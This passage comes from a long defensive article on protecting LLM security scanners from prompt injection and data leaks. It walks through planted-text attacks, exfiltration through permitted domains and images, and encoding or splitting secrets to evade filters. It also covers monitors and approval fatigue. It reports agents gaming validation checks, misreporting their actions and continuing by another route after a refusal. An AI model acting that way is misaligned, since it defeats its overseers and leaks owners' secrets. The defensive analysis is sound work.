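| Saves the key in a private report | Security team | Yes | The policy allows it, though the report rarely needs the key |

In the third row, the reader's choice is still untrusted, so the operator's policy has to make an exception to let that choice influence the next test. Costa and colleagues allow for such exceptions because a choice from a short list carries too little information to contain an injected instruction.

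The attacker gets the scanner to test the review form, but doesn't get the key. Encoding the key, a trick that got past GitHub's scan for credentials, wouldn't help, because the encoded version inherits the key's label.

All this depends on the initial labels, and web pages don't come with any. A cautious default would label everything behind a login as readable only by the security team. It would need exceptions, because many forms contain a hidden anti-forgery token that the browser must send back with the form. The program would have to let the scanner return that token, but only to the site that issued it and only in the field meant for it.

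### What the separation costs

CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) calls its performance comparable. Other measurements found larger losses. Costa and colleagues compared FIDES with an ordinary agent, both using GPT-4o. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), Garby, Gordon and Sands ran CaMeL on the banking tasks with and without its policy checks, using two models. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) applied the FIDES policy in its own framework.

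| Test on AgentDojo | Tasks completed without the policy | Tasks completed with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FIDES, office work | 75.0% | 59.0% |
| FIDES, travel | 70.0% | 41.0% |
| FIDES, banking | 98.8% | 52.5% |
| FIDES, workplace chat | 93.3% | 47.6% |
| CaMeL, banking | 66.7% and 70.8% | 37.5% with both models |
| FIDES policy in another framework, all tasks | 83.7% | 33.2% |

After checking the results by hand, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful injections against the ordinary agent and none against FIDES with its policy. Without the policy, FIDES allowed 21, so hiding data from the planner didn't stop every injection by itself.

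Part of the drop in task completion comes from the choice of policy. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* also tested a policy based on where data came from, which completed 62.5% of the tasks and, like the FIDES policy, kept the attack success rate below 1%. The drop is also smaller with stronger models. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) applied CaMeL to teams of agents working on industrial equipment data. With no data policies switched on, CaMeL lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most failures occurred because the planner had to commit to a plan before it could read the data.

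That is a serious problem for a scanner, which keeps revising its plan as the site responds. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require such replanning. They wrote 60 new tasks that all require it, and CaMeL was much less useful on them. Ma and colleagues report that CaMeL completed none of these tasks, though it stopped every attack.

A scanner built entirely this way would probably find few of the flaws that justify using a language model. The separation is better suited to the predictable parts of a scan, such as running a standard set of tests on each form. The scanner can do its open-ended exploration on a copy with no real secrets, where a hijacked planner has much less to steal.

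### Gaps in the tracking

Garby and colleagues found ways for secrets to leak despite CaMeL's labels. Suppose a program starts with a public variable set to "true" and changes it to "false" only if a secret bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the program never changes the variable, so it keeps its public label even though its value reveals that the balance is high. CaMeL also retries failed programs from outside the interpreter that tracks the labels. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and an attacker who can cause enough retries could recover all of it.

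By design, FIDES tracks only direct flows of data, so someone who can watch the order of an agent's tool calls may still learn something about the secrets that influenced them. Costa and colleagues accept this because a stricter rule would forbid almost any public action after the agent had read something confidential. For a scanner, these leaks are much harder to exploit than a key in a public comment, but they mean that FIDES doesn't guarantee that no information about secrets can get out.

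An open-ended request can defeat the separation. One banking task asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. With the policy checks off, CaMeL's planner wrote a program that could carry out whichever instruction the file contained, which gave the file's author control of the agent. An operator who tells a scanner to follow any testing advice it finds risks the same result.

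The protection can also fail when agents give each other work. Of the 20 penetration-testing frameworks that Rahul Dev T Y and Nath describe, 11 use several agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL but without data policies, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. An instruction planted in the applicant database ended up in the summary, which the coordinating agent included in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

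Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels and having the interpreter reject any instruction that contained tool output. On their benchmark, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and zero with the separate channels. In a scanner, the agent that explores the site should never paste a review into the instructions for the agent that tests forms.

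### The Rule of Two

Operators who can't rebuild a scanner can still divide its work. The Agents Rule of Two, which Meta published in October 2025 and Microsoft recommends for build pipelines, limits an unsupervised session to two of three properties: untrusted input, private access, and the ability to change or send things. The limit applies to each session separately, so one scan can read untrusted text while another handles private data. If a single task needs all three properties, a person should supervise it.

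The kettle shop could run three scans:

- A scan of the live site reads real reviews and submits a few harmless forms, but has no access to private pages.
- A scan of the support pages runs on a copy with invented reviews, where it can change whatever it likes.
- A review of outsiders' code has access to the shop's private code, but can only write a report that the security team reads.

The scans must not share notes automatically, because a planted review from one could then reach the credentials in another. The rule doesn't make every pair of properties safe. An agent with no private data can still fill a site with spam or, as in Friendly Fire, run a malicious program.

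### The case against using such agents

The AI Now Institute thinks that restrictions like these won't solve the problem. It recommends against letting any AI agent read untrusted data if the agent can execute arbitrary code or has access to security-critical systems, if an automated pipeline uses its output without sanitising it, or if its output informs security decisions. Nearly every LLM scanner meets at least one of these conditions, because its report is meant to inform security decisions. The advice is aimed at organisations with safety-critical operations, especially those in cyber defence, national security and critical infrastructure.

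AI Now argues that models can't reliably separate data from instructions, and that the usual safeguards have weaknesses. Sandboxes contain bugs, including two disclosed in Claude Code's sandbox in 2026. A hostile program could identify its sandbox and exploit a known flaw to escape. Human approval is also unreliable, because people tend to trust automated systems and pay less attention after many similar requests. Someone without security training might not recognise an attack. Approving every step also removes most of the benefit of automation, and taking away the agent's ability to run commands makes it less useful.

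These are good reasons not to rely on a single safeguard. Friendly Fire didn't include a sandbox escape, but the published flaws show that escapes are possible. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues partly agree with AI Now. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current models, but they believe developers can secure agents built for one application by restricting what those agents do.

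The main reply is that reduced access limits the loss even if every attack on the model succeeds:

expected loss = probability of a successful attack × loss if it succeeds

Detectors and better models make a successful attack less likely, but nobody can measure that likelihood well when the attacker adapts. The operator can estimate the loss from a successful attack by listing what the scanner can read, change and reach, and can reduce it by restricting that access. AI Now accepts that limiting an agent's access may reduce the attack surface.

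If the kettle shop runs its scanner on a separate machine against a copy with invented data, an attacker who escapes the sandbox finds no customer records or working shop keys. They might still steal the source code or the scanner's report of unfixed weaknesses, and they could try to break into other systems from that machine. That is a much smaller loss than the customer database, and many companies could reasonably accept it in return for finding flaws earlier.

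The reply is weaker for an organisation that can't make a realistic copy. If a power company could test its control system only by giving an agent access to the live equipment, the worst case would include physical damage, which no choice of test account would make acceptable. AI Now's advice is sound in that case, and the company should use conventional tools and human testers.

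## Proving a leak without publishing the secret

The planted review in the kettle shop gave the scanner a way to confirm a weakness, and the scanner had no better way to do it. If the scanner has a safe way to prove each kind of exposure it looks for, no legitimate test needs to put a live secret where outsiders can read it, and the operator can forbid this without exception. The model may still believe the review, but it will then use a harmless test to check the weakness.

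The best proof is usually a canary planted in a test account, because it involves no real secret. When the scanner has already found a real secret, the operator can, in order of preference, keep it in a private evidence store, show a masked version, or record a keyed fingerprint.

### How far human testers may go

Under the disclosure policies described earlier, outside researchers must stop once they have confirmed a weakness or come across sensitive data. CERT/CC also forbids them from intentionally opening stored data unless it relates directly to the vulnerability. US Department of Justice guidance suggests that an organisation could let researchers view sensitive information only as far as they need to identify the flaw, and bar them from keeping any of it. Sprocket Security's *Safety Framework for Autonomous Offensive Security Agents* applies the same idea to automated testers, and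 an agent fails if it extracts whole tables when one row would be enough.

Automated testers can go much further than this. XBOW, which sells one, offers three settings in its *Impact demonstration*. At the lowest, the tester only confirms that a vulnerability is exploitable. At the default, it also investigates what an attacker could do with the vulnerability, such as reading database tables. At the highest, it uses captured credentials to move into other systems. XBOW considers the default appropriate for most live sites, and a site's owner is entitled to authorise it. But an operator who wants the scanner to follow the researchers' rules needs the lowest setting.

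XBOW's *The OpenAI and Hugging Face Incident* describes an agent that ran without a stopping rule in XBOW's own lab, because the company forgot to switch on the safety controls for the first version of this feature. The agent found a way to run code on the target, collected credentials, then mapped users in Slack and looked around in Amazon's cloud.

The stopping rule, applied strictly, would end a scan at the first customer record if the scanner used a support employee's login on a live shop. The rule becomes practical when the records the scanner normally reaches are fake.

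### A canary in a test account

Suppose the kettle shop has two test customers, and the operator puts a long random string in the delivery notes of the second customer's order. The scanner logs in as the first customer. If it retrieves the string, the scan has proved that one customer can read another's order, without accessing a real customer's data.

XBOW's *Validate results with canary tokens* describes this arrangement in a commercial product. Customers can plant canaries in private account fields, a file on the server's disk, a database table or an internal web server. The canary must be somewhere the scanner's account is not authorized to access, or the scanner may find it without demonstrating any flaw. XBOW also has the customer check beforehand that the canary is in place, because otherwise a scan might find nothing only because the canary was missing.

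The component that directs XBOW's attack agents gets the canary's location and its SHA-256 hash, a fixed-length string computed from the canary. The agents don't receive the canary. A program can use the hash to recognise the correct canary, but an agent can't recover a random canary from the hash, so it has to retrieve the canary from the application.

*AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2025), a talk about XBOW's methods, describes real flaws found with canaries. Canaries planted by hand led an agent to an authorisation bypass in Redmine, a project management program. A canary on an internal server revealed a flaw in Apache Druid, a database, that let outsiders send requests to that server.

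A canary proves that a particular value was reachable, not that every order is exposed, though the same code usually handles all of them. Canaries also work only for flaws that reveal information. A flaw that lets a customer change the price of a kettle needs other evidence, such as an altered test order.

Canaries can mislead when they appear in the wrong place. XBOW advises customers to keep them out of logs, error messages and any source code they hand over, and to change them after each assessment. A canary that looks like a key must also not grant access to anything, because a working key would be a real secret.

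### A private evidence store

Sometimes the scanner finds a real key, perhaps in a file a developer published by mistake. The owner needs to know which key it is, but the model's input doesn't need to include the key itself.

Ridge Security's *Your Pentest Agent Needs the Credential. Its LLM Doesn't* (2026) describes a program that stores secrets privately and gives the model only a label for each, much as the dual LLM pattern does with untrusted text. The model can still infer that a token has leaked and propose testing whether it opens an administrator's page. The program checks that the rules allow that use, then inserts the real token and sends the request. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, similarly requires keeping credentials out of an agent's memory, prompts, logs and working files.

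A store provides the fullest evidence of the four, because the owner can open it and see the value beside the request that obtained it. The owner needs both, because the value alone doesn't show that an outsider could have obtained it. A key read through a support login looks the same as one read from a public page.

The scanner should be able to add to the store but never read from it, since an attacker could later plant a comment requesting its contents. The program also must not insert a stored value into anything public, such as a product review.

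Secrets are hard to recognise because, as Ridge points out, test results are full of harmless identifiers and hashes that resemble credentials. A strict filter hides information the scanner needs, while a loose one misses real secrets. Copies of a secret can also survive in caches, error reports and saved conversations. Ridge lists a dozen related benchmarks and finds that none tests the whole process, so buyers have little basis for comparing products.

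The store also holds working credentials in one place, which makes it worth stealing. The owner should revoke each key as soon as it arrives and delete the stored copy once it is no longer needed.

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes web security standards, released an early version of its *Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard* in 2026. The standard's implementation guide, *Reporting*, recommends attaching raw logs, screenshots and network traces to every finding, and re-running the most serious findings before the report is final. Both practices protect well against invented findings, but with a disguised leak they would expose the key again. The report can instead refer to a trace in the private store, and the operator can limit automatic re-runs to requests that change nothing. The standard itself has separate requirements for protecting credentials that a tester discovers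 and for handling sensitive evidence.

### Masked values

A report often has to be shared more widely than the evidence store. OWASP's *WSTG*, a guide for human testers, recommends masking passwords, personal information and card details in written findings. If the report shows only the last four characters of a delivery key, the shop can tell which key to revoke, but readers can't use the key.

A masked value is weak evidence of a leak, because a model can invent the four visible characters as easily as it can copy them. It is useful evidence only if an ordinary program, rather than the model, extracted it from the recorded response. A program should also do the masking, because in PortSwigger's defended lab the scanner's model stopped masking the key when the planted text gave it a reason to reveal it.

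Masking is unsafe for short secrets. Showing the last four characters of a random 32-character hexadecimal key leaves about 5 × 10³³ possibilities for the other 28, but showing the last four digits of a six-digit code leaves only 100 possible codes. Masking the value in the text also doesn't help if the attached screenshot shows the whole key.

### Keyed fingerprints

Suppose the kettle shop sends customers a six-digit code for collecting a parcel, and the scanner finds such a code on a public page. The developers want to know whether the code is live or an example someone typed in. They can only find out through an exact comparison, but nobody wants to put the code in the report.

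Reporting a hash of a six-digit code would let the developers confirm the leak by hashing their live codes and looking for a match, but it would also let anyone else who reads the report recover the code. There are only a million possible codes, from 000000 to 999999, and an ordinary laptop can hash them all in about a second.

Storing passwords raises the same problem. OWASP's requirements, as reproduced in HCL Software's *OWASP Application Security Verification Standard Report*, call for a salt (a random value mixed into each hash) and a hashing function that can be made slower. A salt stops an attacker from reusing one set of calculations against many passwords, but an attacker who can see the salt has no more possibilities to try for a single code than before. Slowing each guess to a tenth of a second lengthens the search to about 28 hours on one processor, but an attacker can use more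 processors.

A long random key doesn't have this weakness. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, and trying them all at a trillion guesses a second would take about 10¹⁹ years, so a plain hash of such a key reveals nothing useful to someone who doesn't already have the key. Session tokens are normally long and random, but passwords often aren't, which explains some apparently conflicting advice. OWASP's *Annotated Application Security Verification Standard* permits session tokens in logs if the application hashes them, while an older version of the requirements listed hashes among the data that could help an attacker.

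For the collection code, the operator can use a keyed fingerprint:

fingerprint = HMAC(k, code)

HMAC is a standard function that mixes a secret key, k, into the hash. If k is a random 256-bit key, someone who has the fingerprint but not k can still list a million codes but can't compute the fingerprint of any of them. The developers, who have k, can compute the fingerprints of their live codes and check for a match.

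| What the report contains | Guesses needed, at most |
| --- | --- |
| Plain hash of a six-digit code | 1,000,000 |
| Hash of a six-digit code with a visible salt | 1,000,000 |
| Plain hash of a random 128-bit key | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| Keyed fingerprint of a six-digit code, k unknown | 1.2 × 10⁷⁷, to find k |
| Keyed fingerprint of a six-digit code, k leaked | 1,000,000 |

The last row shows why k must stay outside the model. If k were in the scanner's prompt, a planted comment could get the scanner to publish it, and a million guesses would again be enough to find the secret. A separate program should hold k and compute the fingerprint from the recorded response.

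That program also mustn't return fingerprints of arbitrary values supplied by the model. Otherwise, an attacker steering the model could submit every possible code and compare the results with the fingerprint in the report, without learning k.

A matching fingerprint proves that the scanner's program captured the same value the owner holds. It doesn't show how the scanner got the value, and a reader without k can't check it. With the same k, the same secret always produces the same fingerprint, which may reveal that two customers share a password, so the operator should use a new k for each scan.

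The weakness of plain hashes affects some canaries too. XBOW's instructions give an administrator's email address as an example of a value to look for. An agent might guess that address and check it against the hash. A random string in the same field would be safer because it would be far too long to guess.

### A checker outside the model

An ordinary program should check whether the evidence confirms the finding, using the recorded requests and responses. If the model decides, the attacker's text can influence the decision. Agents can also misreport their actions, as they sometimes did in tests of three agents by Singapore AISI (2026), a government AI safety institute, and its partners.

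For the kettle shop's canary, it could confirm a finding only if:

1. The canary appears in a response to an account that has no right to see it.
2. The scanner was permitted to make the request that produced the response.
3. No earlier request from the scanner contained the canary.

When the first test customer opens the second one's order, all three are true. The program confirms the flaw and saves the trace privately. If the scanner broke its limits to get the canary, the exposure may still be real, but the finding goes to a person, who first needs to find out how the scanner got past those limits.

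The last rule deals with the disguised leak. If the scanner reads a canary on a support page and posts it in a public review, the checker rejects the finding because the scanner itself made the canary public. The operator can still have a program test the review form separately with a made-up key.

Many flaws can be proven without a canary. To prove SQL injection, Dolan-Gavitt asks the agent for two requests, one that should make the database pause for one second and another for five. A program sends both and measures the difference in response time. For cross-site scripting, a program opens the address the agent supplies in a browser and checks whether a harmless message appears on the right site. XBOW contrasts the timing test with the obvious alternative of retrieving a table of usernames, which would leak data.

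The rules have to be precise, because agents look for shortcuts even without an attacker. Dolan-Gavitt describes three ways that agents passed the cross-site scripting check without finding a real flaw. In one, the checking program didn't verify what kind of address it had received, so the agent submitted an address that produced the message by itself. Canaries were more robust because an agent can't easily guess a random string. A planted comment could suggest such a shortcut, but the worst result would be a false finding.

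A program that accepts the contents of a standard system file as proof will sometimes be wrong. In one of Dolan-Gavitt's examples, the agent had read the password file on its own machine. But a stricter program that requires a method for reading any file on the server will reject real flaws that expose only some files.

### Results from automated testers

Dolan-Gavitt argues that models can't yet be trusted to validate their own findings, because vulnerabilities are so rare that even an accurate judge will raise mostly false alarms, as injection detectors do. XBOW instead used fixed checks when its agents attacked thousands of web applications from Docker Hub, a public library of packaged software. The agents made 100 attempts at each applicable type of flaw. By August 2025 the company had reported 174 vulnerabilities, and about 650 more issues were still unreported. Of the reported vulnerabilities,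 46% were reflected cross-site scripting, which a checker can confirm without retrieving any secret.

XBOW's tester also reached the top of the US leaderboard on HackerOne, a bug bounty platform, after reporting 285 vulnerabilities. Dolan-Gavitt credits this to the same method, according to NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*.

These are counts of reports, so they don't establish a false-positive rate, despite the "zero" in the talk's title. Dolan-Gavitt acknowledges that a canary can reveal behaviour the developers intended. Software for home storage devices, for instance, is often designed to let its owner read every file.

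A model acting as the judge did less well in another project. tl;dr sec, a security newsletter, reports that Joseph Thacker and a colleague built an automated bug hunter with a second bot used only to disprove findings. The second bot cut the share of findings that were false positives from 80% to 60%. If it discarded no real findings, it removed 50 of every 80 false ones, which is useful, but a person still had to reject three of every five remaining reports. The two projects had different targets, so these results aren't directly comparable with XBOW's.

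Deterministic checks, which always give the same verdict on the same evidence, don't yet cover everything. In June 2026, XBOW (2026) said that most of its checks were deterministic, but that it judged complex flaws in an application's logic against a generated threat model. Buyers should ask which findings depend on a model's judgement and what input that model receives. OWASP recommends that vendors disclose false-positive rates by severity and explain how they measured them.

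### Faults that affect only real accounts

A canary in a new test account can miss leaks that affect real customers. The kettle shop may have moved its oldest customers from an earlier system, leaving some with permissions that no new account receives. A fault might also appear only for customers with hundreds of orders, or when two real customers load the same page at once.

The operator can make the invented accounts more like real ones by importing them through the same process as the old accounts and giving them long histories. An employee who has been an ordinary customer since before the move could also agree to have a canary added to their saved addresses, which would test a real account without exposing anyone's information.

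If the fault depends on real data, the operator can keep the model out of the final step. The scanner first demonstrates the fault on an invented record. A program then makes the same request for one real record chosen by the owner, compares keyed fingerprints, and returns to the model only whether they match. The program saves the response in the private store, or discards it if the owner doesn't need it.

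Dolan-Gavitt considers access to other users' records and flaws in business logic inherently difficult to validate automatically, though canaries help with some of them. When the scanner can't prove a flaw, it should report its suspicion as unconfirmed and leave the test to a person. A tester who has the owner's permission can open one affected record, stop there and report the flaw privately. This is slower than an automatic proof but doesn't require letting the scanner publish real data.

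## Checking what leaves the scanner

A program outside the model needs to enforce the operator's ban on publishing live secrets. It has to check everything the scanner sends, because an attacker can leak data through any channel it misses.

### Ways out

MITRE's *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques, covers any tool that an agent can use to write something. Its examples include emails, documents, customer records and even generated images. The kettle shop's scanner has at least these ways out:

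| Way out | Who might read the data |
| --- | --- |
| Requests to the shop | Anyone with access to the server's logs |
| Reviews, comments and public profiles | Every visitor |
| The findings report | The security team, and anyone they forward it to |
| Build logs and activity records | Everyone who can open the log, and any company that stores it |
| Code commits and pull requests | Everyone with access to the repository, now or later |
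| Links and images | The owner of the server they point to, once someone opens them |
| Requests to outside servers | The owner of the server |

Logs are easy to overlook. Anthropic's desktop app, for example, can export activity records to a server the customer chooses. Anthropic says the app doesn't check this export against the list of places its agent may contact.

The report is sometimes public from the start, as when Guan got a review agent to post its findings as a comment. A private report can also leak data when someone opens it. If the scanner puts an image in the report, the reader's browser requests the image from the address the scanner wrote, and that address can contain stolen data. Willison describes a similar flaw from May 2026 in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent for office work. The agent could email its own user without approval, and the emails could include images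 from outside servers. Opening such an email could send an attacker links for downloading the user's files, even though the agent had written only to the user.

The safest report is therefore plain text. If the security team needs screenshots, the program that displays the report can load them from the private evidence store and block content from anywhere else.

### The output filter

An output filter is a check outside the model that blocks or masks secrets before the scanner sends or publishes anything. It can recognise a secret by its exact value, its format or its origin.

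Exact matching compares outgoing text with the secrets the scanner is known to hold, such as its own passwords. This works well for long random keys, which almost never appear by chance. Short secrets cause more false alarms. If the shop has 10,000 live six-digit collection codes, a random six-digit order number has a 1 in 100 chance of matching one.

The filter can store a keyed fingerprint of each of the shop's secrets, which avoids keeping all the secrets in a file worth stealing. It then compares each fingerprint with the fingerprint of every stretch of text that is as long as the secret. For a 32-character secret, a 500-character review contains 500 − 32 + 1 = 469 such stretches, which a computer can check almost instantly.

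Exact matching can't find a secret that nobody has listed. GitHub masks a project's stored secrets in its build logs, but GitHub's *About secrets* tells projects to register any other sensitive values themselves. GitHub also warns against storing structured data as one secret. If a project stores a whole settings file that way, the filter looks for the whole file and may miss a single password from it.

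Pattern matching can find unlisted secrets by their format. GitHub's *Secrets reference* lists the kinds that GitHub masks automatically, including several types of Azure key and the details programs use to connect to databases. But the delivery key might have no distinctive format. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) suggests flagging any long, unreadable string in a tool call. That would catch the key, but it would also flag many strings that a scanner sends in ordinary tests.

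A pattern filter would also flag the fake keys that the scanner uses to test forms. The program that generates these keys can add them to a list of exceptions. The model must not be able to add to that list, because a planted review could cause it to list a real key as fake.

Blocking by origin doesn't depend on what the text looks like. The data labels described earlier do this precisely, but a cruder version is much easier to build. Once a session has opened a private page, the program refuses any later request in that session that would write to a public place. The scanner then can't test the review form after visiting the support pages, so the operator has to test the form in a separate session. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* recommends a similar separation between reading private data and sending requests to the network.

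### Altered and divided values

Text matching can fail if an attacker gets the model to alter the secret before sending it. *The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) tested this on an agent using GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The agent held a fake secret and had to summarise a web page. The page included a request, presented as a routine technical step, to disclose the secret either unchanged or in one of five altered forms.

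Without a filter, 56.7% of attempts leaked the secret. A filter that looked for the exact value reduced this only to 50.0%, because it stopped only the unaltered secret. Rahman and Kim then built a filter that undid all five alterations before checking the text, and no attempts succeeded. But when they tried three alterations they hadn't built the filter to handle, 33.3% of attempts succeeded, the same rate as for those three with no filter.

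GitHub likewise says it can't guarantee that its log masking will work, because there are many ways to transform a secret.

An attacker can also have the model divide the secret between several requests. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that used a small language model and automatically previewed web pages. Across 480 runs, malicious pages got the agent to send out private data about 89% of the time. Checks on the agent's final answer missed 95% of the successful attacks, because the data went out in web requests and the answer looked harmless. Dividing the data reduced the leakage measurable in any single request by 73%, enough to get past simple filters. A filter can store earlier requests and look for fragments of the secret, but short fragments also turn up in innocent text.

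Altering a secret or dividing it up doesn't change where the data came from or where it is going. Lan and colleagues found that restricting the agent to approved domains and checking redirects worked considerably better than adding defences to the prompt. Rahman and Kim point out that a strict list of allowed destinations stops altered and divided secrets from reaching any unlisted address, because it blocks requests regardless of their contents. It also blocks legitimate requests to unlisted addresses.

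The shop's program can combine the checks:

1. Block a request if its destination isn't permitted for this test.
2. Block it if the session has read private data and outsiders can read the destination.
3. Block it if the text matches a known secret or a key format.

None of these rules uses the model's explanation. The text check is still useful because it can catch a key from a page that someone wrongly classified as public.

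Claude Code's approval model applies a similar rule. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says the model is designed never to approve sending secrets to an outside destination, and that it checks whether a repository is public or private before code goes there. But a model applying such a rule makes mistakes. In Anthropic's tests, an earlier version missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. The shop's three rules are simple enough for an ordinary program to apply.

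GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a system that holds back an agent's output until the agent has finished. The agent can read a repository but can only queue its changes. Ordinary programs then discard any kind of change the project hasn't allowed, limit the number of changes, and remove secrets and unwanted web addresses. GitHub's *Threat Detection* adds a separate job that checks for leaked secrets and malicious code before the system applies any changes.

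That arrangement would suit a scanner's reports, comments and commits, but not its requests to the site under test, because the scanner needs each response to choose its next test. The program has to check those requests individually before they leave.

### Permitted destinations and the Claude Cowork case

A list of permitted destinations can fail to stop a leak even when the program enforces it correctly. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, ran code in a virtual machine that could contact only certain domains. In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released a preview, the security company PromptArmor showed how an attacker could steal files from it. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes a document with hidden instructions that got the agent to upload a user's confidential files to the attacker's Anthropic account, without anyone having to approve the upload. Anthropic's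 servers were on the list because the product needed them, so the network check let the files through.

PromptArmor says the security researcher Johann Rehberger had already reported the weakness in Anthropic's chat product, and that Anthropic had acknowledged it without fixing it.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes each entry on the list as "a capability grant", though the company had thought of the list as a filter on destinations. Permitting a domain also permits everything the agent can do there, which in this case included uploading files to a stranger's account. Anthropic added a program that inspects requests to its servers and accepts only those carrying the session's own token. For cloud sessions, Anthropic now enforces the list outside the agent's isolated environment, so the agent can't change or bypass it.

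Willison has collected similar failures. Superhuman, an email program, allowed images from a Google domain that also hosts forms, so an attacker could make the agent send the contents of private emails to a form. Salesforce's list of allowed domains included one that had expired, and researchers bought it. The default list for Google's Antigravity, a coding tool, included a site whose purpose is to record incoming requests.

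For the kettle shop, "the scanner may contact our website" is a poor entry because it also covers the review form. A better entry might allow the scanner only to change the delivery notes on a test order while logged in as a particular test customer. Someone also has to check the list regularly, because a permitted site can add a comment form or change owners.

Narrow entries take time to write and will sometimes block a useful test. The operator can start with the actions in the test plan and add others when the log shows the scanner needed them. A person should make those additions, because an attacker may have persuaded the scanner that it needs a new destination.

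### Signals that should stop a scan

A leak may look ordinary in the log. Anthropic warns that once injected text has led an agent to send data out, the record may show only a successful, authorised request. It is therefore more useful to look at combinations of events, or at requests that don't fit the job:

- The scanner reads a sensitive page and then writes to a public place.
- A job that should only read sends a request that changes something.
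- An outgoing request names an internal address that isn't part of the test, including in its Host header.

To use the first signal, the operator needs a list of sensitive pages and public forms. The second is reliable only if the program can identify which requests change data, and the type of request isn't always enough to tell. The third can indicate that an attacker is using the scanner to reach a system closed to outsiders. PortSwigger notes that the scanner might then post that system's response as a comment, which would combine two of the signals.

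Suppose the kettle shop's operator has made the mistake of testing the support pages and the review form in the same session. The log might look like this:

| Time | Event | What the monitor does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10:02 | The scanner logs in to a test account with support access | Nothing |
| 10:03 | It changes the delivery note on a test order | Nothing, because outsiders can't read the note |
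| 10:04 | It opens a support page that displays the delivery key | Marks the session as having read private data |
| 10:06 | It opens a page of kettle reviews | Nothing |
| 10:07 | It tries to submit a review containing 44 unreadable characters, which match no known secret | Blocks the request and stops the scan |

The monitor should stop the scan at the 10:07 attempt. Text matching has failed, possibly because the model altered the key, but the session has read private data and is now writing to a public page. The earlier events are normal parts of the scan, and if the monitor stopped at any of them, the scanner couldn't test the support pages. The monitor has to act before the request leaves. If it only sends an alert, anyone watching the product page could copy the text before staff read the alert.

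If the scanner blocked the request but let the scan continue, the model could try something else. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, describes an interviewee who refused several of an agent's requests. The agent carried on using another approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the intended limit.

Claude Code stops and asks a person after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. This suits a coding agent, which can often recover from a false alarm by finding a safer method. In a well-planned scan, a session should never read private data and then write somewhere public, so the operator can stop the scan at the first attempt.

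The monitor should run outside the scanner's machine. GitHub's system records activity at the firewall, the program that forwards requests to the language model, and the gateway to the agent's tools. An outside monitor also avoids a problem Anthropic's customers had with Cowork, whose virtual machine prevented their security software from monitoring the agent.

### Human approval

Asking a person to approve every risky action gives less protection than it seems to. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. To measure carelessness, the company paid for a study of 1,053 professional testers, each of whom saw one clearly dangerous command during a coding session. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more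 prompts. Anthropic's approval model blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the approval model the default. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Even so, the decline during a session fits the usual account of approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them.

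Asking a reviewer to check more actions can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred. The second guard can have the worse outcome because checking routine actions uses up the attention needed to catch the dangerous one.

People also approve actions that go too far even when they are paying some attention. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people wrote their own rules for an agent. Of the 148 actions that exceeded the task and ran under those rules, people had approved 133. Most of the rules required the agent to ask for approval, which left the decision for later. A flat ban on the relevant use of private data would have blocked every excessive action of that kind without blocking any that the tasks required.

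The operator should likewise forbid publishing live secrets and never offer it for approval. Approval is better suited to a few decisions that depend on circumstances, such as running a destructive test on the live site, adding a permitted destination, or sending a report outside the company. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans but only 3% of its individual permission requests. People may reject a plan because they dislike the design, but the difference suggests they examine one large decision more closely than many small ones.

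Reviewers also tend to trust a confident automated answer, which is known as automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. A security engineer who sees "confirmed vulnerability" at the top of a request may be similarly inclined to trust it, although reviewing a scan isn't much like reading a mammogram.

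The approval prompt often makes the decision harder. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports about agents and files. Actions had run with automatic approval in 80 of those 105, and the prompt was uninformative in 31, often because it showed a command without explaining its effect.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests what a reviewer needs to see. In its main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file that contains raw invoice data, but the file has an ordinary name and nothing in the request reveals the problem.

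They divided 80 volunteers between four versions of the approval screen. Each person judged six acceptable requests and six unsafe ones.

| What the screen displayed | Unsafe requests approved | Acceptable requests approved | Median time per decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
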